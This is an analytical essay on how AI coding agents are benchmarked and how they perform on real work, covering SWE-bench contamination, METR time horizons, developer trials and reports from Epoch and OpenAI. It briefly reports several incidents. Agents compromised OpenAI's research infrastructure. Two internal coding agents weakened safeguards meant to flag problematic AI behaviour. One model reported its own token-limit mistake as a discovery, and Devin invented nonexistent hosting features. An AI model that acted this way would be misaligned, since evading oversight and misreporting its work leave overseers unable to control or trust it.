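The benchmark also gives the same score, zero, to a near miss and a badly wrong attempt. In one task, Devin had to add an option to every dataset in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. It made the change correctly in several files but missed two datasets, so it failed. In another task, from the algebra library sympy, it edited the wrong part of the code and changed only one of the four comparison operations it needed to change. Cognition called that attempt "quite far from being correct". A person could have finished the first task in minutes but would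 have had to start the second again.

### A lost bet and a rising score

In March 2024, a reader bet a friend at even odds that some agent would score above 80% on SWE-bench within six months. By the time he paid, he had decided that the benchmark was so broken that nobody could have won, though he admitted he would have lost anyway.

His complaint had some basis. In August 2024, OpenAI published a review in which 93 software developers checked 1,699 of the tasks. They flagged 61% for tests that might reject a valid fix and 38% for issues that were too vague. OpenAI kept 500 tasks that passed the review and released them as SWE-bench Verified, which soon replaced the original as the standard test.

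Scores on the new set rose quickly. GPT-4o had scored between 23% and 39%, depending on the harness. In a forum thread started by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, Aaron Staley put the best score at about 64% in April 2025 and 75% that August. He cited these scores sceptically, because matching *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of very fast progress, would have required 85% by the end of August.

Another reader of the March 2024 discussion had fitted a curve to the early scores and projected at least 80% by November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 came out that month and scored 76.8% using the very small mini-SWE-agent, so the projection was close, although it was for the original benchmark. The best score was 93.9% on 7 May 2026, according to 8Seneca's *Every AI Coding Assistant Ranked by SWE-bench Verified Results* (2026). By mid-June it was 95.0%, which Digital Applied (2026) credits to Claude Fable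 5. The man who bet on 80% was therefore wrong about the date by more than a year, though these scores are for an easier set of tasks.

### Why the score stopped being useful

At a score of 95%, only 25 tasks remain unsolved, and each percentage point represents five tasks. Well before scores reached that level, the benchmark was already a poor way to distinguish between strong models. In a February 2026 comparison described by Willison, which used the same instructions for every model, Opus 4.5 came first, about one point ahead of the newer Opus 4.6. That same month, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 could handle tasks more than twice as long as Opus 4.5 could.

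Some of the remaining tasks may also be impossible to solve fairly. In February 2026, OpenAI re-examined 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those tasks, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the whole set, which the developers had already checked in 2024. A model that scores 95% must pass at least 57 of them. Some of these passes are probably fair, because a model that has learned a project's conventions can often predict the name or wording a test requires, but it is hard to believe that all of them are.

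The more worrying explanation is that models memorized the fixes during training. Every task is a public bug with a public fix, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI found that the leading models it tested could reproduce the original fix, or details of the issue, for some of the tasks. It then stopped reporting Verified scores for its own models.

Solutions can also leak through the issue itself or the comments below it. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan et al., 2024) found such leaks in 33% of the fixes counted as successful when SWE-agent ran with GPT-4 on the original benchmark. In another 31%, the tests were too weak to show that the fix was right. Excluding these cases lowered the success rate from 12.47% to 3.97%. Nobody seems to have done the same analysis for Devin, but it worked on a sample of the same issues, so its 13.86% is probably inflated as well.

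Nearly all recent scores also come from the companies that made the models. Digital Applied found that 99 of the 100 entries on one popular leaderboard were self-reported. SWE-bench Verified can still identify weak models, since the 83 models that 8Seneca lists averaged 63.4%, but it can no longer show which leading agent is best or how far any of them is from doing an engineer's job.

### The successors

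Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, created SWE-bench Pro as a harder replacement that requires larger code changes. Scores on SWE-bench Pro in November 2026 depend heavily on who ran the test. Morph (2026), a vendor of coding tools, lists two sets of scores. On the public tasks, where Scale runs every model in the same harness, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 leads with 61.5% and GPT-5.4 has 59.1%, a difference within the margin of error. Among the scores that model developers report for their own models, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 89.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 80.0%.

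The two lists have different models at the top, and Scale's leaders are older, so this 28-point gap doesn't measure the value of a good harness. Digital Applied found a gap of 17.3 points between a vendor's own Pro score and the standardized one, and a spread of only 5.2 points when three agents used the same model. Companies can also choose the effort setting, the time limit and the number of attempts. Anyone comparing a 62% with a 90% needs to know whether the same people produced both scores.

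Newer benchmarks are designed to fix particular faults in SWE-bench. DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve (unrelated to the trained model of the same name), has 113 problems in five programming languages. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that experts checked the problems and that the problems come from private code, which reduces the risk that a model has seen the answers. DeepSWE's instructions are brief, unlike the detailed ones in SWE-bench Pro. The independent tester Artificial Analysis has replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its rankings.

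Cognition's FrontierCode is designed to address weak tests. A solution passes only if it has none of the faults that would make a maintainer reject it outright, and a separate score rewards finer points of quality. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false positives (bad solutions that pass) than on SWE-bench Pro. The hardest 100 of its 150 tasks make up the Main set, and the hardest 50 make up the Diamond set. Opus 5.5 scored 54.4% on Main, according to Anthropic's figures as reported by CodeSOTA (2026). It scored 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the latest version of the command-line benchmark.

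In the autumn of 2026, one model had scores of 89.9% on one respected coding benchmark and 54.4% on another. The second score is probably closer to what an employer cares about, because a change can pass the tests and still not be fit to merge. When METR (2025) manually reviewed 15 of an agent's pull requests, none was ready to merge as it stood. But Cognition chose the tasks and the standard for the second benchmark, and it sells a coding agent.

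### Almost right and completely right

A benchmark can give credit for each completed part of a job or only for completing the whole job. These two methods produce very different scores, and headlines tend to use whichever sounds better.

In March 2026 the payments company Stripe published a deliberately hard test of whether agents can connect a business's software to its payment system. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 92% on four tasks that combined a server and a web page, a kind of task Stripe had expected models to struggle with. GPT-5.2 averaged 73% on two sets of exercises. The best runs averaged 63 turns, in which agents clicked through web pages and dealt with behaviour that Stripe's documentation barely covered.

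These are average scores, though, and an agent can average 92% without finishing every job. In Stripe's November 2026 evaluation, the average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every check.

The two numbers are quite compatible. If a task had five independent checks and an agent passed each with a probability of 78.1%, it would pass all five with a probability of

0.781^5 ≈ 0.29

With ten independent checks, the figure would be about 8%. A real payment integration probably needs more than five things to work. If so, the failures must cluster, with some runs getting everything right and others failing several checks. SWE-CoWork shows the same pattern more strongly. Its best models passed most of the target tests but completed very few assignments.

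Which figure matters depends on who finishes the work. A developer who was going to review the integration anyway may be happy with four-fifths of it. A shopkeeper who can't read code might not notice that the finished shop takes payments but never records refunds.

Agents do much better when the job is small and the request is clear. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 92% of its runs on Kryukov and Petrov's 21 small Ruby on Rails tasks, each written as a user would file it. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper model, succeeded in 73%. Its 63 runs cost 91 cents in total, so a failed run costs almost nothing if somebody notices the failure.

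### Measuring tasks in human time

A percentage score depends on how hard the tasks are, so 54% on one benchmark can represent more ability than 95% on another. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by expressing difficulty in human working time. METR explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR first pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. If several people succeed, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. When it has no reliable human time for a task, it estimates one. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and a program can check the results.

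An agent then attempts each task several times. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are numbers that METR estimates for each agent. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 and solving gives the 80% horizon:

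T(80%) = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

These horizons measure how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

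The human times also come from people new to the project, whom METR compares to a new employee or a freelancer. An engineer who knows the code well could do many of the two-hour tasks faster. METR thinks of a thousand-hour task as something like a long debugging session, in which each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count, because many people could divide them.

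### The case of Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, METR first estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at about one hour. These two estimates determine the slope of the success curve, β. One hour is 1/14.5 of the 50% horizon, so (1/14.5)^β must equal 1/4, which makes β about 0.52. On that curve, the agent succeeds at 89% of 15-minute tasks, 66% of four-hour tasks and 41% of 29-hour tasks.

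If the agent had a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, its 80% horizon would be 0.32 times its 50% horizon, or about 4 hours 40 minutes. METR's figure was less than a quarter of that. The simple model was nearly right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier, but it has become steadily worse since:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate were constant |
|---|---|---|---|
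| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | about 1 h | 4 h 40 min |

These are METR's initial figures for each model. From the first row to the last, the 50% horizon grew about fifteenfold and the 80% horizon about fourfold.

Part of the discrepancy came from METR's fitting procedure, which included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. When METR (2026) corrected this mistake on 3 March, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 11 hours 59 minutes. A constant failure rate would then predict an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, still more than three times the measured horizon.

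Failures on easy tasks explain much of the rest. METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only improve its record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. A logistic curve treats failure on a trivial task as almost impossible, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve, lowering it for short tasks and raising it for long ones. With the altered data, a constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, which is not far from the fitted value. Agents, like people, sometimes fail easy tasks for reasons that have little to do with the task's length, such as misreading an instruction.

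The mixture of tasks also flattens the curve, because the time a task takes a human is only part of what makes it hard for an agent, as GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks show. Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its own guesses are within a factor of four. It thinks correcting for these errors might raise 80% horizons by around 20%, though it is very unsure. Agents that repair their own mistakes would also produce a flatter curve than a constant failure rate would, but these results aren't enough to separate that effect from the others.

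### How far to trust the horizon

Cotra gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. The agent could do nearly all of the test tasks. METR (2026) notes in a progress report that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. METR had expanded the set in January, raising the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But people had completed and timed only 5 of those 31, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

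Because there are so few long tasks, a handful can change the result substantially. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public cuts Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from a few machine-learning research problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems, and METR thought the scores looked legitimate. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

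The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. METR first estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. On the January tasks, the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. He couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to better people, which could also change the doubling time.

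However, doublings may not all be equally hard. METR's method assumes that a tenfold increase in task length always adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid progress of the GPT-4 period came from crossing this range, where extra length added little difficulty. Above 30 minutes, the relation is close to the one METR assumes, so this doesn't explain the more recent growth.

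### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November, METR published new measurements with much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

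If a week means 40 hours and the figure is a 50% horizon, progress in 2026 has been at the very top of the range Cotra thought likely in January, but well short of the 100 hours she guessed in March. The figure is uncertain because most of the human times in the new set are again estimates.

Results were weaker on tasks that tested judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff rated the designs. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

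Press accounts of the evaluation-design task are slightly inconsistent. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Faisal makes a slightly different claim, that none was good enough for METR to use, and the summary above his article says that "no model cleared the bar" on judgement-heavy work. Yet both articles also report that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

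The summary is the hardest of these statements to defend, because a model that is borderline above a bar has still cleared it. The others can all be true together, since a design may meet a minimum standard of competence without being one that METR would spend money on running. On that reading, the best models have gone in a year from clearly inadequate to barely adequate at one kind of research judgement. METR has only a few such tasks, and Matt Putz, one of the post's contributors, expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

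The critic Ramez Naam thinks that even the measurements on checkable tasks mislead people. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google released about their own employees' use of AI. At 80% success, Faisal puts the real-world horizons, after an adjustment, at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. The extrapolated horizons were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

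Naam's extrapolated figures come from converting the models' scores on a general index of AI ability, not from METR's measurements of those models, so any error in the conversion affects the ratio. The newcomers METR pays might also need an hour or more for a task that takes an employee who knows the code a quarter of an hour. And employees sometimes request things that no one could deliver, whereas METR designs its tasks to have a clear, checkable solution. These differences could plausibly shrink the 33-fold gap a good deal, but they probably don't eliminate it. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the work its employees assign them than on the tasks in METR's original set.

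## What happens on real engineering work

The first public argument about how well an agent did real work was over an Upwork job that Devin took on in one of Cognition's launch videos. The client asked for detailed instructions for using a rented Amazon server to run a published model that finds road damage in photographs. Devin installed the project, got the model working and produced sample results.

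In April 2024 Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, reviewed the video and objected that these results weren't what the client had asked for. He also found that some of the bugs Devin fixed on screen were in files Devin had written. Brown did the job in a little over half an hour, while the time stamps in Devin's window covered several hours.

Getting a stranger's machine-learning project to run was still an achievement for an agent in early 2024. But the video made the work look better than it was, because viewers who watch an agent fix a bug rarely consider whether the agent introduced it.

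### A month with Devin

Detailed accounts from independent users were rare until January 2025, when Husain, Flath and Whitaker published *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*. They had given Devin 20 tasks from their own work at Answer.AI, a small company that regularly tries out AI programming tools. Devin succeeded at three and failed at 14, and the other three were inconclusive.

| Kind of task | Successes | Inconclusive | Failures |
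|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Do research | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analyse existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Change an existing project | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Devin did very well on the first task, which was to copy data from Notion, a note-taking service, into a Google spreadsheet. It read the documentation for both services and told the user which menus to click to give it access. The task took about an hour, but only a few minutes of the user's time. Whitaker then had Devin build a tracker for the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn, using only his phone to direct the work.

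One failure looked like a success at first. A team member asked Devin for a minimal example of a theme, the set of colours and styles that a website's buttons and menus share. Devin sent a link to a page that looked right. When the team member tried to change the theme, nothing happened, because the page was showing the default colours and Devin's theme had no effect.

In another failed task, Devin had to build a feature that compared what a user typed with earlier values in a database and showed a warning if they differed. A team member spent several hours working through Devin's attempts, gave up, and wrote the feature in about 90 minutes.

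Devin also kept going when a task was impossible. One user asked it to put several applications into a single deployment on Railway, a hosting service that doesn't allow this. Devin spent more than a day trying and invented features that Railway doesn't have.

The team couldn't find any pattern that predicted which tasks would work. None of the nine tasks involving existing code succeeded, but this could easily be luck, because if three successes fell at random among 20 tasks, all three would fall outside those nine about 14% of the time. Six of the failures involved nbdev or FastHTML, tools that people at Answer.AI had helped create and that the models of 2024 had probably seen little of in training. Husain said that plenty of documentation and examples hadn't solved the problem. He had less trouble with Cursor, where he could correct the model in smaller steps.

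Unpredictable failures are expensive because the user has to supervise every attempt. Suppose a task would take a developer H minutes to do alone, the agent's result is usable with probability p, and explaining the task and checking the result takes r minutes. If the developer has to start again after a failure, delegating saves time on average only when

r < p × H

At Answer.AI's success rate of 15%, delegating a 90-minute task saves time only if the developer spends no more than 13 minutes on the agent. At a success rate of 67%, the limit is an hour. A developer who can tell in advance which tasks will work can save much more time by delegating only those, but Answer.AI's developers couldn't tell. Whitaker concluded that the tasks Devin could do were so small that he might as well do them himself.

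### Cognition's own figures

The 67% in that example comes from a performance review of Devin that Cognition wrote about 18 months after the launch. Cognition reported that 67% of Devin's pull requests were merged, up from 34% a year earlier, and that Devin had become four times faster at solving problems.

These are a vendor's figures, and a merge rate depends on the tasks as well as the agent. Customers may have learned what to ask for. The rate also excludes tasks that never reach a pull request. At Answer.AI, for example, Devin got stuck collecting papers from Google Scholar and went to sleep, which wouldn't lower its merge rate.

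According to Cognition, Devin is best at tasks with clear requirements and a checkable result that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. Many of them are repetitive jobs that a large company has to do thousands of times:

- Fixing security flaws that a scanning program has already found. At one organisation this took Devin 1.5 minutes per flaw, and human developers 30 minutes.
- Moving old code to a newer language or framework. At a large bank, Devin converted each file in three to four hours, and engineers needed 30 to 40.
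- Writing tests from a set of instructions that an engineer has prepared. Companies typically go from having tests that run 50% to 60% of their code to having tests that run 80% to 90% of it.
- Adding a feature that closely resembles existing ones, such as another page or another type of request.

The speed comparisons seem to leave out the time people spend preparing instructions and reviewing the results. In a migration, one set of instructions can cover hundreds of repositories, so preparation takes little time per file, whereas instructions for a one-off bug are used only once. The test figures measure how much of the code the tests run, but a test can run a line without checking the result.

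Cognition acknowledged that Devin couldn't take an ambiguous project from start to finish on its own judgement. It also usually did worse when the user kept adding requirements after it had started, whereas a junior engineer improves with that sort of coaching. Cognition advised customers to define the work carefully at the start, which leaves them to supply any details missing from the request.

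### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

A customer's decision to merge reflects the customer's standards, which may be low. In a more controlled check in March 2026, METR asked four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by agents, as if deciding whether to merge them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that humans had written and the projects had merged.

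The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so some of their rejections evidently came down to taste or chance. To adjust for this, METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would count as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

Some of these changes broke other code or didn't fully solve the problem, and others worked but were badly written. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the best models of late 2026 would probably do better. The agents also had only one try, while a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the change. An agent could fix many of the problems if a maintainer pointed them out, but then the maintainer would be doing part of the work.

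### Whether agents save developers time

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI tools made experienced developers faster. The 16 participants supplied 246 real issues from large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. METR randomly decided, for each issue, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

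The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but issues took them 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They knew their code so well that they had less to gain from help than most people, and they accepted less than 44% of what the models generated. The result doesn't apply to beginners or to unfamiliar code, but it is a good reason to distrust developers' own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

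METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The returning developers needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. New participants needed an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

Neither estimate is clearly different from zero. However, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, and that the raw figures probably understate the gain. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. The trial therefore covered the tasks where AI mattered less.

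Many developers had also started running several agents at once. If someone supervises three one-hour tasks together and finishes them all in an hour, each task is still recorded as taking an hour, so the measurement misses the time saved. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable and is looking at alternatives, such as analysing recorded coding-agent sessions. The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date, but no equally good experiment has replaced it.

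### More code, but how much more software?

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) avoids the problem of volunteers by studying whole companies. It uses records of about 300 million events, including code changes, closed issues and meetings, from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The records come from Jellyfish, a company that helps managers track engineering work.

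Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare the change in each firm's output after adoption with the change over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that output in the two groups would have changed in the same way without the tools. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because when a firm adopted the tools depended largely on how long security checks and legal approval took.

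| Measure | After adopting coding assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Issues resolved | no significant change | no significant change |

All three increases in code from agents were statistically significant, but only the increase in commits was significant for assistants. An issue counted as resolved once its code was in production. Agents could have made each issue bigger, which would hide a real gain, so Chen and Stratton used a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average predicted time didn't change.

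The headline of Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), which passed on an Ars Technica report from October, slightly overstates the result. The estimated effect on resolved issues was positive but too small to distinguish from zero, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Firms might therefore be delivering 5% or even 10% more software, still well below the growth in code.

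We would expect a small gain, since engineers spend only about 20% of their time writing code, according to Cognition. If they wrote code 30% faster and nothing else changed, a team would finish about 5% more work, which this study probably couldn't detect. But the firms produced 30% more code, which also gave colleagues more to review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision, so checking code took up some of the time saved writing it.

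The results also showed no signs of large job losses. They rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment after firms adopted agents, though employment of engineers could have fallen by up to 13.8%.

The data end in March 2026, and the share of GitHub pull requests drafted by agents more than doubled over the next six months. Newer agents may write code that needs fewer corrections, but reviewers presumably have far more agent-written code to read.

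### What OpenAI sees inside its own company

AI companies use agents more heavily than almost anyone else. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents finish the tasks that its researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Human time the task would take | Finished without help, March | Finished without help, October |
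|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in 25% of tasks on inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes that last result as agents failing 75% of complex tasks. This is too harsh, because the 75% presumably includes tasks that an agent finished after a person intervened. Such help is common. In OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention.

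According to the September report, an AI system reads each session, estimates how long a person would have needed and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain, which makes the success rate too high if agents tend to fail in ways that are hard to recognise. The November report uses a somewhat different method, so figures from the two reports don't match exactly.

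OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March doesn't measure the agents' improvement alone. For example, if a team gave its agents equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks, the agents would finish 52% at OpenAI's success rates. If three-quarters of the tasks were monitoring, the same agents would finish 65.5% without any improvement.

OpenAI's researchers used agents much more for monitoring in August than in January. But they also gave agents longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower success rates. The near-tripling of the success rate on longer tasks seems too large to come only from better delegation, though OpenAI's data can't show how much that contributed.

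Usage has grown even faster. In mid-August, the median researcher's agents used more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. By October the figure was $2,400, or about $600,000 over a 250-day working year, although the computing presumably costs OpenAI much less. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the average researcher's agents ran for a combined 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day.

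In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best agents for three months. Given METR's first trial, this is better evidence of enthusiasm than of time saved. Researchers who spoke to OpenAI still complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop", meaning large amounts of poor output.

People outside AI research also want agents to do long tasks. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* estimates that in May 2026 more than 70% of Codex users asked it to do something that would take a person over an hour. The estimate doesn't measure whether Codex completed those tasks successfully.

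Success rates also don't measure the damage an agent can do. In July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that runs its training sandboxes after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In October, it reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. The harm from one such failure can far outweigh the benefit of a thousand successful small tasks.

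### Work graded by the people who do it

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave agents tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand, whereas OpenAI relied on an AI system to judge success. In the first round, in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Only some of these tasks are software work, but they test how agents handle jobs that nobody designed as a benchmark.

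*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every result. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work.

In a small experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models. The experiment ran and produced a tidy result, so only someone who looked into why the answers were missing would have noticed the mistake. A coding agent that misdiagnoses a software bug can be equally convincing.

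Epoch had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. The staff now partly automate that step. Agents will probably take over much other work in the same way, one kind of task at a time, as they become dependable enough at each.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported another round with newer models available by November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to recycle existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

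If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points between October and November, while OpenAI's gained none. With so few tasks, some of that difference may be chance. But models that tie on benchmarks can clearly still perform differently on real engineering work.

### How far real work lags behind the time horizon

Naam's extrapolated 80% horizons were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. He also compared both companies' data with the original *AI 2027* scenario, which overshoots them by a factor of more than 100. He blames the overestimates on a bias towards neat tasks that a program can grade.

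The size of the ratio depends partly on which models Naam compares. In another chart, he estimates that the best model available on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare each company's data with the models its staff were using.

OpenAI's two success rates also allow a rough check. In the Weibull model that Hamilton fitted to METR's data, if an agent succeeds at tasks of length t with probability S₁ and at tasks twice as long with probability S₂, then

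2^k = ln(S₂) / ln(S₁)

For October, ln(0.35)/ln(0.46) is 1.35, so k is about 0.44. If typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the agents' horizons come out as follows:

| | k | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.47 | 35 minutes | 3 minutes |
| October | 0.44 | 2 hours 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

The October estimate for 80% success is close to the 12 to 16 minutes that Naam's ratios imply for OpenAI, so he hasn't misread the data. But that estimate comes from extending a curve far below the two-hour tasks used to fit it, and the 50% horizon is better supported. If GPT-6 Astra can do a 40-hour task half the time in METR's tests, the gap at 50% is about 18-fold, roughly half of what Naam finds at 80%.

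Some of that gap probably comes from impossible requests, like Answer.AI's deployment on Railway. If one request in ten were impossible, agents would succeed at 51% and 39% of the possible ones. Their 50% horizon would then be three hours and their 80% horizon about 18 minutes. Excluding the impossible requests nearly doubles the 80% horizon, because they cap an agent's success rate at 90% and leave little room for other failures before it drops below 80%.

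The two measures also define success differently. METR gives an agent complete instructions and leaves it alone until a program grades the result. At OpenAI, a task doesn't count as an unaided success if a researcher steps in, even if the researcher had changed their mind or lost patience. That makes the real-work figures look worse, but it reflects a difficulty of real work, where people do change their minds.

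The most important factor may be whose working time is used to measure a task's length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) compared outside contractors with regular maintainers on a few issues in METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. METR's horizons are based mainly on the times of people new to the code, while OpenAI estimates how long its tasks would take a person, who may well be one of its own researchers. If so, this difference could explain much of the 18-fold gap at 50% success and a smaller part of the 33-fold gap at 80%. With so few issues compared, the true factor could be quite different.

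Anthropic's agents may be further ahead than OpenAI's or Google's. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. This figure can't be compared with OpenAI's percentages, because Claude supplied some of the ratings and leading a task under supervision is easier than finishing it alone. Naam reasonably complains that Anthropic publishes too little data to settle whether its agents are ahead.

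Naam also argues that real-work horizons are growing much more slowly than the forecasts predicted. The OpenAI figures only partly support this. In the rough calculation above, the 50% horizon nearly quadruples in seven months, doubling about every 3.7 months, which is almost exactly the rate METR found in its latest tests. The 80% horizon doubles about every 4.3 months. Naam's growth comparison starts in June rather than March, so fast progress in the spring could explain part of the disagreement. Some of the growth since March may also come from researchers learning which tasks to keep for themselves.
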